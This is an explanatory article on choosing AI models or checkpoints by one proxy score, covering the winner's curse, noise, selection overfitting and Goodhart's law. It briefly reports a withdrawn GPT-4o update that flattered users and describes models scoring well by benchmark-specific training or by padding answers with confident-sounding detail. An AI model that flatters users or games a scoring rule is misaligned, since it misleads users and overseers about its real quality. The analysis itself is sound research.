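# Risks of Selecting AI Models or Checkpoints by a Single Proxy Score

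## How models and checkpoints are chosen

Model selection is the choice of one trained AI model from several that a developer, researcher or customer could use. Training usually produces more than one *candidate*, including copies saved at different points (checkpoints), repeat runs that differ only by chance, and versions trained with different data or settings. The chooser wants the candidate that is best on some *target quality*, such as honesty or usefulness to its users. Nobody can measure such a quality directly, so the chooser ranks the candidates by a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for the target quality, and often keeps the one that scores highest. The risks of this practice arise when the score does not accurately reflect the target quality.

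### Runs, checkpoints and test sets

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, to turn an input into an output. A *training run* changes those weights in small steps. At each step, the training program gives the network a batch of examples, computes a *loss* (a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse) and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it. For a language model, the examples are text, and the task is to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls toward 0.

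Training runs can be very long. The first pretraining stage of OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, took about 1.4 million steps and 10 trillion tokens, according to *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026). During a run, the training program saves copies of the current weights to disk, called *checkpoints*. Engineers save them partly so they can recover from crashes, but each checkpoint can also be run as a model.

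*How2Everything* (2026) scored checkpoints of a small OLMo-2 model on How2Bench, a test built from how-to procedures on the web. During one stage of pretraining, the score rose from 0.06 at step 20,000 to 1.51 at step 1,140,000, fell to 1.49 about 400,000 steps later, and ended at 1.59. A further stage of pretraining raised it to 6.39. *Post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent, then lowered it to 5.96. Anyone choosing by How2Bench alone would therefore pick the pretrained model over the assistant.

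Teams usually divide their examples into three sets, as *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes. The learning algorithm runs on the training set. Teams use the development set, which many researchers call the *validation set*, to decide which settings to use and which version to keep. They use the test set only to measure the result, and no decision may depend on it. A *held-out test* in this strict sense is a measurement that played no part in training or choosing the model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which many groups run so that they can compare results. If a team uses a benchmark to pick its model, the benchmark is a validation set for that team, even if the team reports it as a test set.

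### The points at which someone chooses

The earliest choice is between checkpoints from a single training run, which the engineers and researchers doing the training usually compare by validation loss. *TrialJev* (2026), which describes models that judge whether patients qualify for clinical trials, follows the standard procedure: save checkpoints periodically, take the one with the lowest loss on the development set, and evaluate it once on the test set. In two runs, this rule picked the checkpoint at step 200. The team later scored the step-400 checkpoints too, but labelled this an after-the-fact check and did not use it to choose a checkpoint. Software encourages selection by loss through its default settings. For example, the Forgather training toolkit has an option that protects the "best" checkpoint from deletion, and its manual page, *Divergence Detection and Checkpoint Preservation*,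 says that this option compares checkpoints by loss unless the user names another metric.

A team can let the training run finish and then use the score to choose among all the checkpoints, or it can also use the score to decide when to stop training. Under the usual stopping rule, called "patience", training ends once the score has not improved for a set number of passes through the data, and the team keeps the best-scoring checkpoint up to that point. Stopping early saves computing time, but the score then also determines which checkpoints are produced.

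In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst checkpoints in a run was 3.5 percentage points, but choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last one. Choosing the checkpoint that answered the most validation questions correctly worked better than using the loss, though they could not establish that it beat keeping the last checkpoint either. Their runs were mostly small-scale and mathematical, so the figures may not carry over to other kinds of fine-tuning.

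In pretraining, choosing a checkpoint from within a run is probably less common than this literature might suggest. *EvoLM* (2025) notes that practitioners usually train through the full schedule and do not treat intermediate checkpoints as final models. This makes sense because schedules commonly reduce the learning rate towards the end, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run understates what a complete shorter run would have reached.

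Teams also choose between whole runs. Two runs with identical data and code can differ because of the *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Others differ in settings such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each step. Teams commonly compare runs by their loss or accuracy on the validation set; Ng expects a team to try "a lot of ideas" against the same development set. For sweeps over many learning rates, Forgather recommends a setting that automatically aborts a run, without saving it, if its loss shoots up. Choosing among checkpoints as well as runs multiplies the number of candidates. Three seeds, four learning rates and ten checkpoints per run make 120 candidates.

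Model developers also have to choose which pretrained checkpoint to post-train. They tend to compare checkpoints by validation loss and benchmark scores, which measure the model as it is rather than how good a starting point it will be. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports on two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model that both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning. Afterward, the best result was 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% from the later one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a case where the checkpoint with more pretraining did worse. After post-training on mathematics, a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens correctly answered 36.3% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while one from 4.9 trillion correctly answered 29.8%.

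*No Second Run* (2026) proposes a measure of what the raw score leaves out, under the name "learning aptitude". For most of the models it examined, the score after post-training rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data. If *b* is the score at the first measurement, after an amount of data $D_0$, and *k* is the gain from each tenfold increase, then

$$s(D) \approx b + k \log_{10}(D/D_0),$$

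and reaching a target score $s^*$ takes about $D_0 \cdot 10^{(s^*-b)/k}$ of data. Suppose one checkpoint starts at 30 and gains 5 per tenfold increase, while another starts at 25 and gains 10. To reach 45 the first needs a thousand times the initial data and the second only a hundred times. A ranking by starting score would pick the wrong one.

Raw scores have some value here. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tested how well a loss-like measure, computed on ten pretrained models, predicted the results of their post-trained releases on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Two versions of the measure reached rank correlations of 0.915 and 0.964, where 1 means identical rankings. But the ten models came from different families, and their post-trained scores ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%. Ranking models that differ so much is easier than ranking neighbouring checkpoints of one run,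 and the paper draws no conclusions from small differences.

Some teams deliberately use more than one measure to judge checkpoints. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a project that gave a model extra pretraining on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The team checked the validation loss in that field, whether training had stayed stable, and whether the model had kept its general abilities. It also compared fine-tuning the original checkpoint directly with fine-tuning it after the extra pretraining. Only a better result from the second approach counted in the new checkpoint's favour. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Japanese developers saved a checkpoint every 0.25 billion tokens while training a model to find facts in long texts. They looked for a checkpoint that balanced performance on that task with performance on a benchmark of general Japanese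 writing, rather than taking the top scorer on the task.

After post-training, a company has to decide which *release candidate* to ship. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's procedure, and was published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that had flattered users. Staff first run the candidate on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and so on, which the company treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is". Experts converse with it to get a sense of how it behaves. Safety evaluations can block the launch. Finally, a small number of users receive the new model in an A/B test, a live comparison with the current one, and OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The procedure uses several measures, but it can still amount to selection by a single score if the company ends up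 relying on one of them to decide.

The customer, either a business or a programmer, makes the last choice, among finished models. Customers usually have the developers' benchmark tables, public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, and perhaps a trial on their own tasks, but they don't see checkpoints or validation losses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between two anonymous answers, and some developers have tested several private variants there before publishing one. Any model a customer considers has already been selected several times, possibly on the same kind of score.

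### Choosing by a score and training on it

All these choices can follow one rule. Let *C* be the set of candidates, *V* the validation set and *S*(*c*; *V*) the proxy score of candidate *c* on it, with the sign turned round if the score is a loss. The rule is to keep

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} S(c; V),$$

where "arg max" means the candidate at which *S* is largest. What the chooser actually wants is the candidate with the largest *Q*(*c*), the target quality. The cost of the rule is the difference between the *Q* of that candidate and the *Q* of $\hat{c}$. If *S* always put the candidates in the same order as *Q*, the cost would be zero, even if the scores themselves were far off.

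Selection of this kind changes no weights, so it can only return a model already in *C*. Training on a score changes the weights to raise that score. In reinforcement learning at OpenAI, for instance, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training program changes the weights so that highly rated responses become more likely. Over many steps, this can produce behaviour that no earlier candidate had. A single selection is much weaker, because choosing one checkpoint out of 31 passes at most log₂ 31, or about five bits, of information from the score into the final model. A flaw in the score can therefore do less damage when people only select by it, though the potential damage grows with the number of candidates. A team that repeatedly varies its latest winner and selects again is, in effect, slowly training the model by hand.

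Ordinary training needs a score that responds smoothly to tiny changes in the weights. Accuracy doesn't, because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so developers train on a loss instead. Selection has no such restriction, and developers can rank checkpoints by accuracy or anything else they can measure. It is a little odd, then, that they so often still use the loss. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) observe that the choice of criterion is often ad hoc. They trained small classifiers on 26 tables of data and a larger network on two image collections, then compared the checkpoint each criterion picked with the best one in the whole run. When training ran to the end, ranking by the target metric often did about as well as ranking by a loss, or better. With patience-based stopping, the order of the criteria changed in several settings,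 and no criterion was best in every setting.

The same signal can be used both to train a model and to select it. In OpenAI's account, thumbs-up clicks were a reward during training and later a measure in the A/B test. A good test result on that measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because training has already pushed the model towards it.

### Why one number appeals

People still choose models by a single score mostly because it works well enough in practice. Validation loss takes little compute because the program scores answers that already exist, so the model need not generate any. A single number also lets a team rank dozens of versions quickly. Ng compares two classifiers that look for cat pictures. When the first labels a picture as a cat, it is right 95% of the time, and it finds 90% of the cats. The corresponding figures for the second are 98% and 85%. Neither is plainly better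 on these two measures, but when each pair is combined into an F1 score, the first scores higher, at 92.4 to 91.0. *Metrics*, a set of 2019 course notes from Full Stack Deep Learning, likewise advises teams to pick a formula that combines the measures they care about.

A single score also lets a team compare this month's model with last month's or a competitor's. It helps end arguments too, which is convenient for an organisation with a launch date. A tester who finds that a model "feels" slightly wrong has no figure to set against a two-point gain. But the score may only hide a disagreement about how much each kind of error matters. Ng's second classifier would be the better choice if false alarms mattered more than missed cats, and the F1 score can't settle whether they do.

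The best-known warning about relying on such numbers comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper on British monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first to mention what became *Goodhart's law*. He claimed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An obvious cause of the breakdown in Goodhart's setting, which McIntyre (2000) also points to, is that financial institutions can respond to a rule by inventing new kinds of asset. A saved checkpoint cannot respond to being ranked, because its weights are fixed. If the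 law also holds for checkpoints, it must hold for other reasons, the most basic of which is that a checkpoint's score is partly due to luck.

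## Picking the highest score from noisy measurements

A checkpoint's score depends partly on which questions are in the test. A second test with new questions from the same source would give a slightly different score. For a single checkpoint, these errors cancel out on average. But when someone picks the top scorer from many checkpoints, those with lucky errors are more likely to win, so the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

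### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Write the score of candidate *i* as

$$S_i = Q_i + E_i,$$

where $Q_i$ is its true quality and $E_i$ is the error. For now, "true quality" only means the score the candidate would get on an endless supply of similar questions. Assume that the errors average zero, follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and are independent from one candidate to the next.

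If all the candidates are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the largest error. For two candidates, the expected size of that error has an exact formula. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. If both numbers come from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), their average is zero in expectation and the expected distance between them is 2/√π. The expected maximum is therefore 1/√π, or about 0.56. Larger numbers of candidates need numerical calculation:

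| Number of candidates | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The *selection strength*, $m_n$, is how far the chosen candidate's score is expected to lie above the average of all *n* candidates, in standard deviations. It grows quickly at first as *n* increases, then very slowly. For 120 candidates from three seeds, four learning rates and ten checkpoints per run, it would be about 2.6 if their scores were independent. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tries many private variants on Chatbot Arena and publishes the best.

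Real candidates also differ in quality. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true qualities. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is

$$m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Only a fraction of this lead, $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, is real. The rest is error, and it would vanish on a new test.

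Take ten checkpoints with a true spread of 1 point and an error of 2 points. The scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 points, so the winner leads the average by about 1.54 × 2.24 = 3.4 points. The real fraction is 1/(1+4), or one fifth, which leaves about 0.7 points of genuine advantage. Changing the number of candidates or the size of the error gives:

| Candidates | Error (points) | Winner's expected lead | Real part | Luck |
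|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |

In every row, the top scorer is still better on average than a candidate picked at random. But choosing by score is an inefficient way to improve a model when the error is large. Going from 10 to 100 candidates raises the winner's real quality by about 0.4 points, while luck inflates its score by a further 1.7. Keeping 10 candidates and halving the error improves real quality by about as much and makes the winner's score far more reliable.

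Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, analysed the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. They showed that the chosen option should on average fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three options of equal value and an error of one unit, the expected shortfall is 0.85, as in the table for three candidates. The shortfall shrinks when the options differ in true value, because an option far ahead of the others doesn't need a lucky error to be chosen. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the shortfall at 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. (The original figure for one unit apart was 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.) The chance of picking the best option is 73% in the first case and 98%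 in the second, compared with one in three when the options are equal.

### Where the error comes from

If a model answers a fraction *p* of all such questions correctly, its accuracy on *k* randomly drawn questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

At 70% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, the same as in the ten-checkpoint example. Many benchmarks have about 500 questions. Halving the error takes four times as many.

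That formula overstates the problem when all the candidates answer the same questions, as they usually do. An unusually hard set of 500 questions lowers every score without changing the ranking. The noise in the ranking depends on how often two candidates disagree, meaning that exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a fraction *d* of the questions and their accuracies are close, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly √(*d*/*k*). Two models at 70% with unrelated mistakes would disagree on 42% of questions, giving an error of 2.9 points on the difference. Neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes. If they disagree on 10% of questions, the error on the difference falls to 1.4 points, equivalent to an independent error of 1 point per checkpoint. This moves the example from the first row of the table to the third, where half of the winner's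 lead is real.

On the same test patients, one of the two largest versions of *TrialJev*, the clinical-trial screening model, was 0.86 points more accurate than the other. Each version's accuracy had a 95% interval of about 3 points either way, so the two intervals overlapped almost completely. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.05 to 1.61 points, which looks like a small but real advantage. But on the 15 patients in the development set, the version that did better on the test scored lower, at 77.9% against 79.0%. A team choosing between them on that set would have picked the version that later did worse.

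The number of test items can also be misleading when the items are not independent. The TrialJev test had 6,975 patient–trial pairs, and if these were independent, the interval around each accuracy would be under 1 point either way. But the pairs came from only 50 patients, and one patient with an awkward record can affect a hundred pairs at once. TrialJev calculated its intervals by resampling patients rather than pairs, which is why they were so much wider. Similar clusters occur whenever a benchmark has many questions about one passage or many variants of one problem.

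Language models add other kinds of noise. *MaP* (Wang, Tian et al., 2025) distinguishes noise in the measurement from noise in the weights. Measurement noise arises, for instance, when a model picks its words partly at random. Suppose a checkpoint solves a given problem 60% of the time. A single attempt scores 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.49, while the average of 16 attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.12. More attempts don't reduce the noise that comes from which problems happen to be in the test.

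Noise in the weights comes from training. Each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so a checkpoint saved a few hundred steps earlier or later can score differently even if the model has learned nothing important in between. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, through pretraining on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores rose overall but fluctuated between checkpoints in every task category except machine translation. Answers to individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, often until late in training. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

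Across the roughly one hundred checkpoints in the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter run, the multiple-choice score had a mean of 50.7 and a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would on average be about 7 points above the mean. The average over all the task categories had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so choosing by that average would inflate the winner's score much less. Some of the variation could be real, since a checkpoint that scored higher might also do better on new multiple-choice questions. The standard deviation doesn't separate real differences from luck with the test questions.

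### Selection as a kind of overfitting

In machine learning, *overfitting* usually means fitting a model to accidents of its training examples. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that it can also happen when people choose a model's settings. They generated 1,000 small data sets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each to minimise an estimate of its error. The estimate fell steadily as the tuning went on. The true error, which they could calculate because they had generated the data, fell for the first 30 to 40 rounds and then began to rise.

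Cawley and Talbot also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simpler version had one setting for how quickly similarity between examples falls off with distance, while the flexible version had one for every input variable. The flexible version had the higher test error on most of the data sets, even though it is identical to the simpler one when all those settings are equal, and so could never do worse if tuned perfectly. On a set of heart-disease records, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, against 16.7% for the simpler version. With more settings to adjust, the tuning procedure could fit the noise in the data more closely.

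Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance is at least as important in a score used for selection as being unbiased, meaning right on average. A validation score that is 5 points too high for every candidate still leads to the right choice, although it is a poor estimate of performance. The wrong choice is often the result when a score is right on average but swings by 5 points from one sample of questions to the next. When Cawley and Talbot increased their validation sets from 64 to 256 examples, the chosen settings were closer to the best ones and there were fewer bad outcomes.

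Their classifiers were tiny by current standards, and their tuning procedure could try a continuous range of settings. Choosing among 11 saved checkpoints gives far fewer chances to overfit, so their results can't show how large the effect is for language models.

### An experiment on fine-tuning runs

Chang and colleagues designed their 2026 study of supervised fine-tuning to separate three claims that people often treat as one: that more validation data improves the choice of checkpoint, that a selection rule beats choosing by validation loss, and that the rule beats simply keeping the last checkpoint, which needs no validation data. A rule can satisfy the first two claims and still do no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

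The researchers started with 75 completed runs on open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 saved checkpoints, for a total of 1,038. They compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint from each run. The *loss* rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The *accuracy* rule has each checkpoint write answers to the validation questions and keeps the one with the most correct answers. The *agreement* rule, which needs no answer key, finds the most common answer to each question among the run's own checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. The researchers varied the number of validation examples while keeping the runs, the checkpoints and the separate test questions fixed.

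The main analysis covered 60 runs on mathematics, with validation sets growing from 32 examples to a little over 300. For a replication, the team trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, having fixed the procedure before training started, and increased the validation set from 32 questions to 1,024. The results, in percentage points of accuracy on the separate test, were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

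| Comparison | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule: full validation set vs 32 examples | +0.32 [0.10, 0.56] | +0.87 [0.55, 1.32] |
| Accuracy rule vs loss rule | +0.71 [0.25, 1.22] | +1.05 [0.47, 1.39] |
| Accuracy rule vs last checkpoint | +0.01 [−0.33, 0.35] | +0.09 [−0.06, 0.22] |
| Agreement rule: full validation set vs 32 examples | +0.29 [0.11, 0.50] | +0.27 [0.17, 0.37] |
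| Agreement rule vs loss rule | +0.85 [0.36, 1.40] | +1.08 [0.50, 1.50] |
| Agreement rule vs last checkpoint | +0.15 [−0.08, 0.37] | +0.12 [−0.03, 0.28] |

More validation data improved both the accuracy and agreement rules, but neither clearly beat using the last checkpoint. With only 32 mathematics examples, the accuracy rule averaged 0.31 points below the last checkpoint, although the interval for that difference also included zero. The extra data mostly closed that gap.

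The intervals include an average gain of about a third of a point in mathematics, so they don't rule out a benefit from selection. Results also varied between setups. The accuracy rule did better than the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 combinations of model, task and training method, and worse in the other 10. A similar test with 1,024 separate grade-school mathematics questions gave an average gain of 0.35 points over the last checkpoint, but with only four setups the interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34.

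Increasing the mathematics validation set from 32 examples to over 300, however, improved the loss rule's choices by only 0.05 points, with an interval that included zero, and the rule still did worse than keeping the last checkpoint. If sampling noise in the validation set were the main cause of its poor choices, ten times as many examples should have helped much more. More likely, lower loss stops corresponding to higher accuracy during fine-tuning, which more data of the same kind can't fix.

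Chang and colleagues also measured the winner's curse directly. They split each run's test questions into two halves, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both. They repeated this for 200 different splits of all 75 runs. The chosen checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing and grading on the same questions. The agreement rule had a smaller inflation, from −0.03 to +0.28 points, presumably because it never used the correct answers.

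Noise alone could produce most of the 3.5-point gap between the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run. Eleven equally good checkpoints, each with an independent error of 1 point, would show an average gap of about 3.2 points. Early checkpoints are often truly worse than later ones, so the observed gap isn't all noise, but a team can't treat it as the amount they would gain by choosing well.

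### When a whole field reuses a test

The same worry applies to public benchmarks, where thousands of researchers may test ideas for years. Every time someone keeps a change because it raised the score, a little information about the test questions passes into the next model. In the worst case, someone can score well above half on a true-or-false test without knowing any of the answers, by submitting hundreds of random answer sheets, keeping those that score above half, and taking a majority vote on each question.

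Researchers who looked for this kind of damage found less than they had feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used collections of labelled pictures, following the original methods as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one collection and 11 to 14 on the other. But models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too, and improvements on the old test went with even larger improvements on the new. If the gains had come from years of reusing the old test, the later models should have lost more of their advantage. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where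 entrants see their scores on one set of examples but are ranked at the end on another. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the visible set.

The experiment by Chang and colleagues seems to contradict this, since nearly all of the gain there disappeared on new questions. The results differ mostly because τ and σ differ. ImageNet's widely used validation set has 50,000 pictures, so the error in a model's measured accuracy is about 0.2 points. The models that Recht and colleagues compared differed by many points, so nearly all of a winner's lead there is real. Checkpoints late in one fine-tuning run may differ by only a few tenths of a point, and a team may have only a few hundred questions for comparing them. Evidence that benchmarks survived years of reuse is therefore much less reassuring for someone choosing between neighbouring checkpoints on a small test than for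 someone comparing models that differ widely on a large one.

### Reducing the damage

The simplest precaution is to test the winner again on questions that were not used to choose it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality, however many candidates there were. In the ten-checkpoint example, the winner's expected lead would fall from 3.4 points to 0.7. The estimate stays unbiased only if the team accepts the result. If the team dislikes the result, tests the runner-up and keeps whichever scores higher, it is using the new test as another validation set.

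When a team compares whole training methods, each with its own tuning, it has to include the selection step in the test. Cawley and Talbot recommend choosing the settings separately for each split of the data, without using that split's test examples. Otherwise, the comparison favours the method most prone to overfitting during selection. This can take a lot of compute for large models, since it may mean repeating the training.

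It also helps to report an interval for the difference between the winner and a sensible alternative on the same new questions, rather than a separate interval for each. Small gains require large tests to detect. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of questions, it takes about 8,000 questions for a 0.7-point difference to be two standard errors from zero. Many teams that choose a checkpoint for a lead of this size can't tell whether they've gained anything. An interval calculated on the questions used to pick the winner can't tell them either, because the selection has already inflated the winner's lead.

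For fine-tuning, it makes sense to keep the last checkpoint unless there is evidence that another is better. This avoids selecting a checkpoint for a lucky score, and Chang and colleagues found no clear average gain from the alternatives. Their runs had fixed lengths and learning rates that fell steadily toward the end, which favours the last checkpoint. It would be a poor choice for a run that had become unstable or had continued long after the model began to memorise its training examples.

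If the team wants to predict how good the winner is but has no new test available, it can shrink the winner's score towards the average. In the ten-checkpoint example, multiplying the lead of 3.4 points by the real fraction of one fifth gives an estimated lead of 0.7 points. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian corrections of this kind. The correction requires an estimate of τ, which is hard to get from a handful of checkpoints.

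Shrinkage can change the ranking when some candidates have been tested more than others, but not when all the scores have the same amount of error. Suppose one checkpoint scores 4 points above average on 100 questions and another scores 2.5 points above average on 2,000, with accuracies near 70% and a standard deviation of 1 point in true accuracy. Their expected real leads are about 0.2 and 1.2 points, so the checkpoint with the lower score is the better choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, argues that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants. Someone who only wants to choose well may be able to use the raw estimates, while someone who has to forecast the winner's results needs to correct them.

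A team can also average the weights of several recent checkpoints instead of choosing one. Wang and colleagues describe each checkpoint's weights as an ideal set of weights plus random noise. If the noise in *N* checkpoints is independent, averaging their weights divides its variance by *N*. Neighbouring checkpoints share much of their training history, so the reduction is probably smaller. Wang and colleagues tested the method by measuring how closely the order of benchmark scores matched the order of training, on a scale where 1 means that every checkpoint scored higher than the one before it. Averaging the last four checkpoints raised this figure on 13 of 14 benchmarks. It rose from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE (a reading test), but barely changed on GSM8K (a set of grade-school mathematics problems) and fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge). A steadier rise in scores is some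 evidence of better measurement, but averaging would also hide a real setback during training.

Nishida and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints usually raised scores as well as making them steadier. With one of the averages they tried, their largest model's overall score rose from 47.7 to 48.3, while its standard deviation fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Their mathematical argument explains only the steadiness. They assume the score changes linearly between nearby sets of weights, which implies that an averaged model should score about the same as its members do on average. The gain must come from something this approximation leaves out. They also tried having several checkpoints vote on multiple-choice answers. This steadied individual answers more than averaging did, but it required running every checkpoint on every question, whereas an averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single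 checkpoint.

Averaging removes the winner's curse only if the team decides in advance which checkpoints to combine. Nishida and colleagues tried averages of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints. A developer who made all five averages and kept the top scorer would again be choosing among five candidates, with a selection strength of up to 1.16.

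## When the score and the wanted quality come apart

Even if a team could test every checkpoint on unlimited benchmark questions, the top scorer might be the wrong choice for the team's purpose. Unlimited questions would remove the effect of luck, so the top scorer would be the best at the benchmark. Whether it is also the right choice depends on how closely benchmark performance follows the target quality among the candidates, which asking more questions doesn't improve.

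### The expected gain from a proxy

Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the target quality across the candidates. It is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If the relation is linear, a candidate whose score is *z* standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρ*z* standard deviations above average. The winner's expected *z* is the selection strength, $m_n$. If $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of the target quality, the winner's expected advantage over a candidate picked at random is therefore

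$$\rho \, m_n \, \sigma_Q.$$

With 27 candidates, the selection strength is 2.0, so a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality gives a gain of 0.5 × 2.0 = 1 standard deviation of quality. If the candidates' quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, the team gains 3 points on average, compared with 6 if it could rank by quality directly. Testing the winner again wouldn't reveal the shortfall, because its high score is genuine but partly due to something the team didn't want.

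The gain is also only an average. If score and quality follow bell curves, the winner in this example still has about a 13% chance of being worse than the average candidate.

Improving the proxy usually helps more than adding candidates. Going from 27 candidates to 100 raises the expected gain from 1.0 to 1.25 standard deviations, but keeping 27 and raising the correlation between the score and the wanted quality to 0.8 raises it to 1.6. If the correlation is negative, choosing the top scorer is worse than choosing at random, and adding candidates makes it even worse.

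Measurement noise lowers the correlation further. When ten checkpoints have a true spread of 1 point and an error of 2 points, the measured score correlates at about 0.45 with the error-free score. If the error-free score correlates at 0.5 with the target quality, and the errors are unrelated to that quality, the measured score correlates with the target quality at only 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.22. A bigger test can raise this correlation to at most 0.5.

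The correlation also depends on the range of candidates. Suppose a score equals the target quality plus an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation is 0.98 among models whose quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.45 among checkpoints whose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. A proxy that works well for comparing very different models may therefore be of little use for choosing between similar ones.

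The same caution applies to a second test in *Before They Can Solve*. Three measures correctly ranked three pretrained models by their scores after identical fine-tuning, but those scores were far apart, at 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways choosing by a proxy can go wrong. The gain formula describes the one they call *regressional*. For instance, a multiple-choice science test rewards both knowledge of science and skill at eliminating wrong options. The top scorer tends to be above average at both, but a team that wants a model to explain science to students benefits mainly from the knowledge.

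*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the score by a method that doesn't raise the quality. In model selection, this happens when a team uses one round of scores to decide how to train the next round of candidates. *No Second Run* warns that mixing fine-tuning data into pretraining too early can raise a model's scores but reduce what post-training could later add. A team that compared recipes by those scores would then adopt the worse recipe. High scores may have gone with good final models until then because better training produced both, but early mixing can raise the scores without improving the final model.

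In the *adversarial* form, someone with different aims knows how the choice will be made. If a supplier knows that a customer will buy whichever model scores highest on a benchmark, it can train its model on similar questions, whether or not this helps with the customer's work.

The form hardest to detect in advance is *extremal*: the proxy works for ordinary candidates but fails for the extreme ones that selection picks out. Suppose 999 candidates in 1,000 are ordinary, with a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality. One in 1,000 has a quirk that the scoring rule happens to reward, such as padding its answers with confident-sounding detail. The quirk puts its score six standard deviations above average, although its quality is on average no better than anyone else's. The correlation across all candidates is still 0.49, so checking the proxy this way would give almost no warning. But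 the more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one with the quirk will be among them and win:

| Number of candidates | 27 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of including the quirk | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| Expected gain, in standard deviations of quality | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

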